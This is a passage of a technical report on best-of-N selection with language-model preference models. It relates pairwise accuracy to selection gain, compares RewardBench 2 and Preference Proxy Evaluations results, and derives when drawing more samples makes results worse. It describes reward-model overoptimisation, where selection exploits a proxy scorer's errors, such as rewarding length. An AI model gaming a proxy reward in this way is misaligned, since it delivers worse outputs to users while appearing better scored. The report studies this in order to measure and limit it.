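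With waiting time included, the saving depended on the server. When waiting time was weighted heavily and response time grew in proportion to batch size, the saving reached 28.2% of the combined cost, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured response time. When response time didn't depend on batch size, the saving was at most 0.5%, because drawing all the candidates at once was already efficient. The researchers expect typical servers to fall between these extremes, and in their intermediate case the method saved 2.6%.

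## How accurate preference models are, and what accuracy predicts

Preference models put some pairs of outputs in the wrong order, so best-of-N selection gains less with them than it would with a perfect model. Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the output that people prefer or the reference labels mark as better. Random guessing gives 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, pairwise accuracy is enough to estimate the gain from best-of-N.

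### From accuracy to gain

Suppose that the scores and true qualities of a generator's outputs for one prompt are jointly normal. Each then follows a normal distribution, and plotting one against the other gives an elliptical cloud of points. Their correlation, r, is 1 if the score tracks quality perfectly and 0 if it carries no information about quality. An output that scores x standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality r·x standard deviations above the mean. With 16 candidates, the top score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected quality of the selected output is r times that. In general,

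true gain = r × ideal gain

Employers who choose applicants by test score face the same problem. According to Viola's *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), Brogden showed in 1949 that the gain from such tests is proportional to the correlation.

Pairwise accuracy determines r. For two outputs of the same generator, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation r, and the preference model orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. For normal variables, the probability of this is

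accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 65% gives r = 0.45. With 16 candidates, the gain is therefore about 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a perfect scorer. A perfect scorer would need only three candidates to gain slightly more than 0.80.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Gain at N = 16 | Gain at N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
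| 65% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Improving accuracy helps weak scorers most. At N = 16, raising accuracy from 60% to 65% adds 0.26 standard deviations, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.06.

### Where the estimate fails

Accuracy has to be measured on pairs like those in best-of-N selection, where both answers come from the same generator and respond to the same prompt. Benchmarks often pair answers from different models, or a good answer with a deliberately spoiled one. If those pairs are easier to tell apart, an estimate of r based on benchmark accuracy will be too high.

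The estimate also assumes that score and quality are related in the same way at every score. Best-of-N picks from the upper tail, where the relation may be weaker or reversed. Under the normal model, more candidates always help if r is positive, so the model can't describe overoptimisation like that in the blue-sky example.

In many tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for the case where the score is also a yes or no. If a generator is right 30% of the time, and a scorer accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, best-of-N returns a correct answer 55% of the time with 4 candidates and 63% with 16. More candidates don't improve this further, because only 63% of accepted answers are correct.

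Two scorers with the same pairwise accuracy can produce quite different results when used for selection. If the scorer above accepted 10% of wrong answers instead of 20%, the limit would rise to 77%. If it instead accepted 90% of correct answers rather than 80%, the limit would rise only to 66%. Either change would raise pairwise accuracy from 80% to 85%, counting a tie between a right and a wrong answer as half.

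### Benchmark scores and selection

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, tests preference models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, the preference model scores four answers and passes only if it scores the one correct answer highest, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026), which also uses groups of four, points out that this is stricter than pairwise accuracy because one ranking error is enough to fail. A model that orders 80% of pairs correctly would pass 51% of the time if its errors were independent.

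| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judge it accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | It matches the majority result of strong models, with a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It properly declines a harmful request |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly altered one |
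| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers |

The Ties domain consists of questions like the earlier one about rainbow colours. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties questions together count as much as the 495 Focus questions.

The next table gives some of the percentages that Malik and colleagues reported for leading models, all from 2025 or earlier. They tested each judge model both by asking it to pick the best of four answers and by asking it to rate each answer separately, and reported the better result.

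| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Preference model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| PGRM | Preference model | 80.0 | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
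| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had the highest average score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher in maths, so the most accurate model depends on the task. Every model in the table scored lowest on following precise instructions.

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a preference model selects answers. They had 113 models each choose among the same 16 answers to each prompt, using prompts from seven other tests, including maths, coding and factual recall. A model's average RewardBench 2 score correlated with its average best-of-16 result at 0.87. Among the benchmark's domains, factuality scores were the most predictive, and maths scores were especially predictive of maths and coding results.

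Two features of the experiment probably helped to produce such a high figure. One is the generator, an early version of the open model Tulu 3 8B. The team chose it because stronger generators answered too many questions correctly, which left the preference models little to choose between. The other is the wide range of preference models, some of them deliberately bad. The team lists individual results for 17 of its own models, and these give a correlation of 0.92. The correlation falls to 0.66 without the two lowest-scoring models, both trained on data with flipped preference labels. The benchmark reliably identifies very poor preference models but is less useful for choosing between decent ones.

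Occasionally, a scorer that is less accurate on benchmarks is better at selecting answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compares small scorers for answers to questions about images, and the one that selected best among 16 answers was the least accurate on recent benchmarks. The paper also describes a scorer that had learned to distinguish human writing from a model's, which was misleading on a benchmark where models had written both answers.

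### Benchmark scores and training

Benchmark rank predicts results less well when the preference model is used to train a generator. Malik and colleagues used the same 17 preference models to train the Tulu generator by reinforcement learning, and the table shows results for five of them. The two result columns average different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. Before training, the generator averaged 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

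| Preference model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, highest score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, different training prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Tulu, modest score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |

The Llama-based model had the highest benchmark score and the best selection results, but training against it barely improved the generator. A Tulu-based model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark produced a much better generator. The team attributes this to lineage and says the preference model should come from the same family of fine-tuned models as the generator it trains. A mismatch between the preference model's training prompts and the generator's also hurt, though less. The team therefore advises developers to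 apply the recipe of a top-scoring preference model to their own base model. For best-of-N, they consider the benchmark a reasonable guide to choosing an existing preference model.

Lineage may matter less with other training methods. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, which nine preference models then scored. They used each preference model's scores to train a version of Llama to favour the top-scoring answer over a lower-ranked one, through direct preference optimisation (DPO). They put the nine versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes. Training with a preference model from the unrelated InternLM2 family raised Llama's rating from 1178 to 1204, a gain larger than the margin of error. DPO used a fixed set of answers,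 unlike the reinforcement learning runs, which makes it more similar to selection.

This experiment tested which benchmark measures predict training results. The team's benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on pairs of answers from 20 chatbots. The second has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, each with 32 answers from a single generator. The team left out most prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because choosing among the answers makes little difference on those prompts.

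Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the trained models' ratings. How well a preference model ranked the 20 chatbots overall predicted almost nothing about those ratings. Accuracy in a preference model's weaker categories predicted them better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. With only nine models, however, a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96. The 0.80 was also the highest correlation among several variants the team tried.

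### Accuracy on the answers being selected

The second part of Preference Proxy Evaluations allows a direct test of selection, because all 32 answers to a prompt come from one generator. In a November 2026 reanalysis, Viola had 14 scorers, one of which measured only length, choose among the 32 answers to each of about 500 questions in each of the five tests. Every question had at least one correct answer among the 32, so regret, the loss from imperfect selection, is the share of questions on which the scorer chose a wrong answer.

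Viola then checked which statistics rank the scorers in the same order as regret does. The table gives the median Kendall's tau over the five tests, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

| Statistic | Agreement with the order by regret |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy within each question | 0.86 |
| Correlation within each question, averaged | 0.82 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0.66 |
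| Correlation over all questions together | 0.64 |

Mean maximum rank violation, a metric from robotics, measures the largest quality gaps between items that a scorer ranks in the wrong order. Correlation over all questions together predicts best-of-N performance less well than the average correlation within each question. This is probably because it also reflects whether a scorer gives higher scores to easy questions than to hard ones, which doesn't affect best-of-N because it only compares answers to the same question.

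Pairwise accuracy came second to mean maximum rank violation, by 0.82 to 0.87, when Viola compared small language models as guides to choosing training data for a larger one. Pairwise accuracy may have succeeded here partly because every answer is right or wrong, so all mistakes are equally bad. Accuracy and regret were also calculated from the same answers, so the result shows that accuracy summarises selection well on those questions, which is easier than predicting selection on new ones.

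Scorers may select poorly even when the summary statistic is good. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and test, selecting by score did worse than always returning the answer in one fixed position, such as the 7th, with Viola picking the best position in hindsight. An answer's position carries no information about its quality, so any fixed position beats the average only by luck. With 500 questions, luck should put the best of 32 positions less than five points above the average. In those 30 cases, then, choosing among 32 answers by score probably gained less than five points over choosing at random. The section on overoptimisation in language models covers other researchers' work on how results on the same data change as the number of candidates grows.

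Viola's main argument is that a reported correlation may guarantee nothing about the model at the top of the ranking. With 113 candidates, a correlation below 0.987 can't rule out the largest possible loss, and the correlation reported for RewardBench 2 is 0.87. This is a worst case over every conceivable set of scores, including many that no real benchmark would produce, so it doesn't imply that the top model is likely to be a bad choice. Developers can get more direct evidence by testing a few preference models on labelled answers from their own generator.

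### Agreement with people and correctness

Preference Proxy Evaluations measures how often models agree with human votes and how often they pick a correct answer over a wrong one. On human votes, a group of judge models working together had the highest accuracy, 68.6%, and the best single preference model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%. On correctness, Athene averaged 69%, ranging from 59% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, to 79% on a mathematics test.

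A scorer can agree well with human votes but be poor at identifying correct answers, so testing it only against human votes can miss the problem. The flipped-label model in the training table agreed with 62.2% of the human votes, slightly more than the 61.8% for the highest-scoring Tulu-based model. On pairs with a correct and a wrong answer, its accuracy was only 54.5%, compared with 61.6% for the Tulu-based model.

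The right measure of accuracy depends on the goal. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted later votes on trained models better than accuracy on correctness did. Adjusting those later votes for answer style slightly reduced this advantage, while accuracy on correctness remained equally predictive. Preference models therefore probably learn some stylistic preferences from votes.

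Because stories have no correct answer, *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested selection against human rankings. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled any differences. The study then compared preference models in pairs, and the model whose chosen story people had ranked higher won. The paper's StoryReward models, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, lost fewer than 30% of these comparisons. They selected better than their rivals, but this test doesn't measure how close their choices came to the annotators' favourites.

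The team also built a test in which models must pick the preferred story out of four. StoryReward-Qwen scored 75.0%, and the best existing model, GPT-4o used as a judge, scored 66.3%. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had averaged 75.3% on RewardBench 2 but scored only 32.7% on this test, close to the 25% expected from guessing. High accuracy on general questions evidently doesn't carry over to fiction.

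How the team labelled the stories explains part of this gap. In 509 of the 1,133 cases, the preferred story was the one written by a person, and most existing preference models tended to favour stories written by language models. In another 394 cases, four language models ranked the stories and people only checked the result. The ranking of 16 stories is better evidence about selection, because people ranked them and all the candidates came from one generator.

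### The ceiling set by disagreement

Disagreement between raters limits the accuracy any preference model can reach on human votes. If readers split 70 to 30 on a pair, even a perfect model of average opinion will mispredict 30% of their votes. The rate at which two people agree gives a range for this ceiling. The researchers who compared Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed 73% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. It is lowest if readers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. It is highest if every pair is equally divisive, so a preference model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

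The agreement rates reported earlier run from about 62% to 77%, so the ceiling on accuracy could lie anywhere between 62% and 87%. The best result on the Chatbot Arena votes, 68.6%, might be close to that ceiling or far below it. Test designers can raise the ceiling by removing difficult cases. Xia and colleagues started with 600 cases and dropped 91 in which annotators were unsure that the human-written story was the best.

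Random disagreement between raters also makes a preference model look worse at predicting average opinion than it is. If raters' judgements follow the same normal model as the scores, and two raters agree 73% of the time, a perfect predictor of average opinion would match a single rater about 80% of the time. A measured accuracy of 65% then implies a correlation of 0.56 with average opinion instead of 0.45, and a gain at N = 16 of about 0.99 standard deviations instead of 0.80. This correction doesn't apply to correctness, because a preference model that scores a wrong proof above a right one has made an error unless the label is wrong.

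## Conditions under which more samples give worse results

Under the normal model used to convert accuracy into gain, each additional candidate improves the expected result. The claim that a large N is dangerous depends on several premises:

1. The highest-scoring candidate is usually worse than its score suggests.
2. As N grows, the result depends on an ever smaller group of top-scoring outputs.
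3. Within that group, outputs with higher scores are worse on average.
4. The N in use is large enough for that group to matter.
5. Once the result starts to fall, it doesn't recover.

Almost any imperfect preference model scores its top choice too high, and a large N always concentrates selection on the top scores. For more samples to give worse results, quality must also fall as the score rises, which happens only with certain kinds of error.

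### The winner's curse

Suppose each score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. The highest-scoring candidate is then likely to have both high quality and a lucky error. Its advantage over the average score divides between the two in proportion to their variances:

true gain = (top score − average score) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

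If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, half of the top score's advantage over the mean comes from real quality and half from error. With 16 candidates, the top score is on average 2.50 above the mean, with 1.25 from each. With 64 candidates, each part grows to 1.66.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies this result to best-of-N and links it to the winner's curse in auctions and to the "optimizer's curse", the same effect in choices between options with uncertain values. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for an AI system that tests several changes to itself and keeps the one with the best measured result. It notes that animal and plant breeders use the same equation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

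The share of the top score's advantage that reflects real quality equals r², where r is the correlation between score and quality. A preference model with 65% pairwise accuracy has r = 0.45 under the normal model, so only about a fifth of the advantage is real. That real part still grows with N as the total advantage grows. The winner's curse therefore explains why the selected output falls short of its score, but it can't make the best of 64 samples worse than the best of 16.

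### The quantile identity

To see what could cause a downturn, rank each output by its score, so that u is the share of the generator's outputs with lower scores. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the outputs at rank u. As in the earlier calculation of KL divergence, selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by N·u^(N−1). The expected true quality of the selected output is therefore

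V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call this the quantile identity and credit Khalaf and colleagues with the framework behind it. It holds for any generator and preference model, provided that scores don't tie. The weights shift quickly towards the top as N grows:

| N | Half of the weight lies above | Weight on the top 1% of scores |
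|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.1st percentile | 4% |
| 16 | 95.8th percentile | 15% |
| 64 | 98.9th percentile | 47% |
| 256 | 99.7th percentile | 92% |

Errors among only the highest-scoring outputs can make best-of-N selection perform badly when N is large. In a hypothetical example, true quality rises steadily from 0 to 9.9 across the lower-scoring 99% of outputs, but the top-scoring 1% have a quality of 0. The preference model still ranks 98% of pairs correctly. The selected output's average quality is 4.9 with one candidate, peaks at 8.1 with nine or ten, and falls to 5.1 with 64 and 0.8 with 256. With 69 or more candidates, selection does worse than picking an output at random.

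Gui, Shao and colleagues also derive the value of one more candidate. It changes the result only if it outranks the current best, and the change is the difference in Q between the two ranks. The probability that the current best of N ranks below u and the new candidate ranks above u is u^N·(1 − u), which is highest at u = N/(N + 1). After 64 candidates, the effect of the next one therefore depends mainly on how Q changes near the 98.5th percentile. More candidates can lower the average result, V(N), only if Q falls over some range of u.

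Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss such a downturn. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores affects only about 0.2% of random pairs. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that such a fault can change the result by at most 1.6% of the full range of quality at N = 16, but by up to 63% at N = 1,000. They conclude that good results on a pool of limited size can't prove that a larger N is safe.

### Errors independent of quality

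Whether Q falls at the highest scores depends on what those scores imply about quality. Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The score is quality plus an error that doesn't depend on quality. A score of 4 then requires an error of 3 if the answer is correct and 4 if it is wrong. The less likely an error of 4 is relative to an error of 3, the more likely it is that an answer scoring 4 is correct.

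The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, for three error distributions. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. The Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, so very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution.

| Score | Normal errors (standard deviation 1) | Laplace errors (scale 1) | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
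|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each further unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of a correct answer. With Laplace errors, each further unit reduces the probability by the same factor, so a score above 1 is no stronger evidence than a score of 1. With Student-t errors, an error of 100 is almost as probable as one of 99, so a score of 100 provides hardly any evidence of a correct answer.

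Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a general version for any quality scale with upper and lower limits. As N grows, the quality of the selected sample approaches the maximum if errors are normal, levels off between the generator's average and the maximum if they are Laplace, and returns to the generator's average if they are heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, there is therefore a finite best N if any N beats random choice. In the example with correct and wrong answers, the best N is 11 for three degrees of freedom and 22 to 24 for five.

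They also show that, when errors are independent, drawing more candidates is safe for every distribution of quality if and only if the logarithm of the error's probability density is concave. This means each further unit of error must reduce the density by at least as large a factor as the previous unit did. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition.

Scoring errors slow improvement even when more samples still help. With a perfect checker, the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with N, because best-of-N fails only if every candidate is wrong. If the checker's errors are normally distributed, with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, the probability of failure falls more slowly than any power of N.

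In the heavy-tailed case, the downturn may occur only when N is too large to matter in practice. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 candidates with several Student-t distributions, which become more like the normal distribution as the degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, results began to worsen at every correlation between score and quality that they tried, from 0.5 to 0.95. With 30 degrees of freedom, results had not begun to worsen by N = 512, although the theorem guarantees that they eventually will.

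A more accurate preference model delays the downturn and makes it milder. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N from 12 to 32. The loss in quality between the best N and N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

Rare heavy-tailed errors can have the same effect at large N as heavy-tailed errors on every output. If a preference model has normal errors on 999 outputs in 1,000 and a heavy-tailed error on the other one, the average quality of the selected outputs eventually returns to the generator's average as N grows. The heavy-tailed errors have little influence until N approaches 1,000, because a smaller set of candidates usually contains none of them.

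These results assume that quality has an upper limit, which is natural for correctness or marks out of ten. If quality has no limit, the outcome depends on how the upper tail of quality compares with that of the errors. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because a preference model's errors can depend on the kind of answer. For example, a model that has learned to reward length will overrate long, poor answers more than short, poor ones.

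### Poor outputs with the noisiest scores

Normally distributed errors can also make results worse as N grows, if they are larger for poor outputs than for good ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the quality of the selected output approaches the quality level where errors vary most. If that level is below the generator's average, a large enough N gives worse results than taking a single output at random.

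Suppose good answers have quality 1 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, while poor answers have quality 0 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 1. To score 6, a good answer needs an error of 5, or 8.3 standard deviations. A poor answer needs an error of 6, or 6 standard deviations, which is far more likely because the difference in spread outweighs the difference in quality at extreme scores.

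*Decision System Engineering* gives a similar example from auctions. Ten bidders estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them, and one bidder's estimate is exactly right. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. In best-of-N, an accurately scored candidate is likewise at a disadvantage against candidates whose scores are too high.

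In simulations where poorer outputs had noisier scores, Gui, Shao and colleagues found that quality began to fall within 512 candidates at four of the six correlations they tried. At a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at N = 4 and by N = 512 had fallen by 1.94 standard deviations, to well below random choice. At 0.8, it peaked at N = 32 and fell by 0.60 standard deviations. The preference model at 0.8 had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so good accuracy over all outputs doesn't rule out this problem. At 0.9 and 0.95, any decline began beyond 512 candidates.

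### The crossover between correct and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. It shows that the effect of adding a second candidate depends on different properties of the scores than the effect of a very large N.

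A second candidate affects accuracy only if one of the two answers is correct and the other is wrong. If a share p of the generator's answers is correct, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If the correct answer outscores the wrong one with probability A, adding the second candidate changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), so it helps whenever A is above one half. If scores are normally distributed among correct answers and among wrong answers, this requires correct answers to have the higher mean score.

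At very large N, the group with the wider spread wins even if its mean is lower. These two facts give four patterns:

| Scores of correct answers, compared with wrong ones | Effect of a second candidate | Accuracy as N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, spread at least as wide | Helps | Approaches 100% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Helps | Approaches 0% |
| Lower mean, wider spread | Hurts | Approaches 100% |
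| Lower mean, spread no wider | Hurts | Approaches 0% |

The second row is overoptimisation. Yano and colleagues often found this combination in the scores of real preference models, which the next section covers.

To estimate when wrong answers take over, they use the earlier approximation that the highest of N normal scores lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Write μc and σc for the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μw and σw for those of wrong answers. The two highest scores are then equal when

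μc + σc·√(2 log N) = μw + σw·√(2 log N)

Solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, this is exp(1/0.32) = exp(3.125), or about 23 samples.

Yano and colleagues describe the crossover as only a rough scale for the best N. It agreed well with the best N in their simulations, but it can be some way off. If half the answers are correct and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 1.0, direct calculation puts the best N at seven or eight, where about 74% of the selected answers are correct. This falls to 71% by N = 23 and 64% by N = 64. The formula gives the point where the best wrong answer's score catches up with the best correct answer's, but accuracy can start falling well before then. The formula also does not account for the share of answers that are correct.

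The crossover is also very sensitive to the difference in spread. With the same difference in means, reducing the spread difference from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the crossover from 23 samples to about 260, and reducing it to 0.2 moves it to about 270,000. A small error in the estimated spreads can therefore make a nearby downturn seem too distant to matter, or a distant one seem near.

In this analysis, the effect of heavy-tailed scores depends on whether correct or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail. Independent heavy-tailed errors are harmful because they give correct and wrong answers the same tail. If correct answers have the heavier upper tail, more samples eventually help. In general, the group with the heavier tail supplies most of the highest scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the wider spread does, and the higher mean matters only if the spreads are also equal.

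### One turn or several

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N increases, expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This gives the four shapes in the table above: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. Expected quality that falls as N increases can therefore recover at a larger N only if it did not rise first.

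The theorem has three main conditions:

- Scores are continuous, so that ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- True quality is bounded.
- Raising N shifts probability consistently towards higher ranks.

Best-of-N always meets the last condition, because going from N candidates to a larger number M multiplies the probability density at rank u by (M/N)·u^(M−N), which increases with u.

These conditions aren't sufficient, however. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs between the 30th and 50th percentiles of score and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The quantile identity then gives these results:

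| N | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.07 |
| 250 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

As N increases, quality falls, rises and falls again. The proof relies on a result about a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with N.

Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a version that includes the missing condition. As N grows, true quality can't switch between rising and falling more times than Q, the curve of true quality against score rank. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, results can't improve again once they start to get worse, and the best N is the first one at which adding another candidate no longer helps. Some of the stopping rules discussed later rely on this property.

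A single peak is plausible for one prompt but less so for an average over many. If easy prompts peak at a low rank and hard prompts at a high one, the averaged Q can change direction several times. Average results on a benchmark could then dip and recover, even though the results on each prompt change direction only once.

### A limit for any selection method

Some of the loss is unavoidable for any method that uses the same generator and preference model. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret, which they define as the difference in expected true quality between a good target policy and the method's own output. A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The bound depends on two quantities:

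- **Squared error, ε²:** the squared difference between the score and true quality, averaged over the generator's outputs.
- **Coverage, C:** the ratio of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the generator, averaged over the target policy's answers.

Coverage, C, measures how rare the desired answers are among the generator's answers, so a high C means that the generator covers good answers poorly. If the target policy draws only from the best 1% of the generator's answers, in their original proportions, each of those answers becomes 100 times as probable and C is 100.

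For any method and any C of at least 16 that is possible for the generator, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼·√(C·ε²)

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, C is 100 and the root-mean-square error ε is 0.05. The regret can then be at least 0.125, or 2.5 times ε, because the average error can be small even when the errors are large on the few outputs that matter. If the scores are exact for 99% of outputs and wrong by 0.5 for the other 1%, the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, the same as for an error of 0.05 on every output. If that 1% includes the answers the target policy would choose, no method can reliably identify them from the scores alone.

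The bound applies at every N, so a reason to draw fewer samples has to come from a second result, which is specific to best-of-N. Huang and colleagues give an upper limit on its regret with two terms. One shrinks roughly as C/N, because more candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows as √(N·ε²), because selection can make a badly overrated answer up to N times as probable as in a single draw. They also construct cases in which the actual regret grows at about this second rate.

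The best N balances the two parts, but even then the guaranteed regret is proportional to ε^(2/3), which for small errors is larger than the ε in the general bound. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can't do better in general. It can match the general bound, apart from a logarithmic factor, if no answer is far more probable under the target policy than under the generator. This report later discusses the method they propose to close the gap, along with other selection rules.

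These are all worst-case results, so they show that a preference model with a given squared error can fail badly, but not that a typical one will. Squared error is also an imperfect measure of how well a model selects, because shifting or stretching the scores can raise it without changing which candidate wins. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

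## Overoptimisation as measured in language models

In theory, the turning point can come at N = 4, at N = 40,000 or never, depending on the errors a preference model makes among its highest scores. Finding it for a real model requires measuring true quality at many values of N. This is expensive with human judges, because estimating a preference rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 votes for each N. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large preference model in place of people.

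### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a gold model as the truth. This was a 6-billion-parameter preference model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used 90,000 of these pairs to train the proxies, which were smaller preference models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Best-of-N then selected answers by proxy score, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

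Averaged over many prompts, the gold score of the selected answer rose with N, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Scores on single prompts were much more erratic. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score and a much lower gold score, and the best of 30,000 described a pothole.

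Drawing 60,000 fresh answers for every measurement would be wasteful, so the team used a shortcut from WebGPT. It sorts a pool of K answers to one prompt by proxy score. The i-th answer from the bottom wins a random draw of N answers if it is drawn and the other N − 1 all rank below it. The probability of this is the number of ways to choose N − 1 answers from the i − 1 below it, divided by the number of ways to choose N from K. Weighting each answer's true quality by its probability of winning and adding the results gives the expected true quality of the winner for any N up to K. For two draws from the four blue-sky answers, the weights on D, A, B and C are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives the 5.67 reported earlier. The estimate becomes less reliable as N approaches K, because it then depends on only the few top-scoring answers to each prompt.

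### The fitted curve

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the average gold score:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold score over a single sample, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. The formula was chosen using results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results of an experiment that went up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

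The gain peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, so the best d is α/(2β) and the largest gain is α²/(4β). For illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats. Solving log N − (N − 1)/N = 6.25 gives N ≈ 1,400.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
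| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. With these values, 64 samples give 92% of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 samples give 93%. The location of the peak is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the gain would peak at about 12 samples and fall to zero by about 1,400.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants as different kinds of error. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, while the gold score initially rises with d at rate α. The difference between these rates reflects the winner's curse. They attribute β, which produces the downturn in the gold score, mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a learned rule such as "longer is better" stops working.

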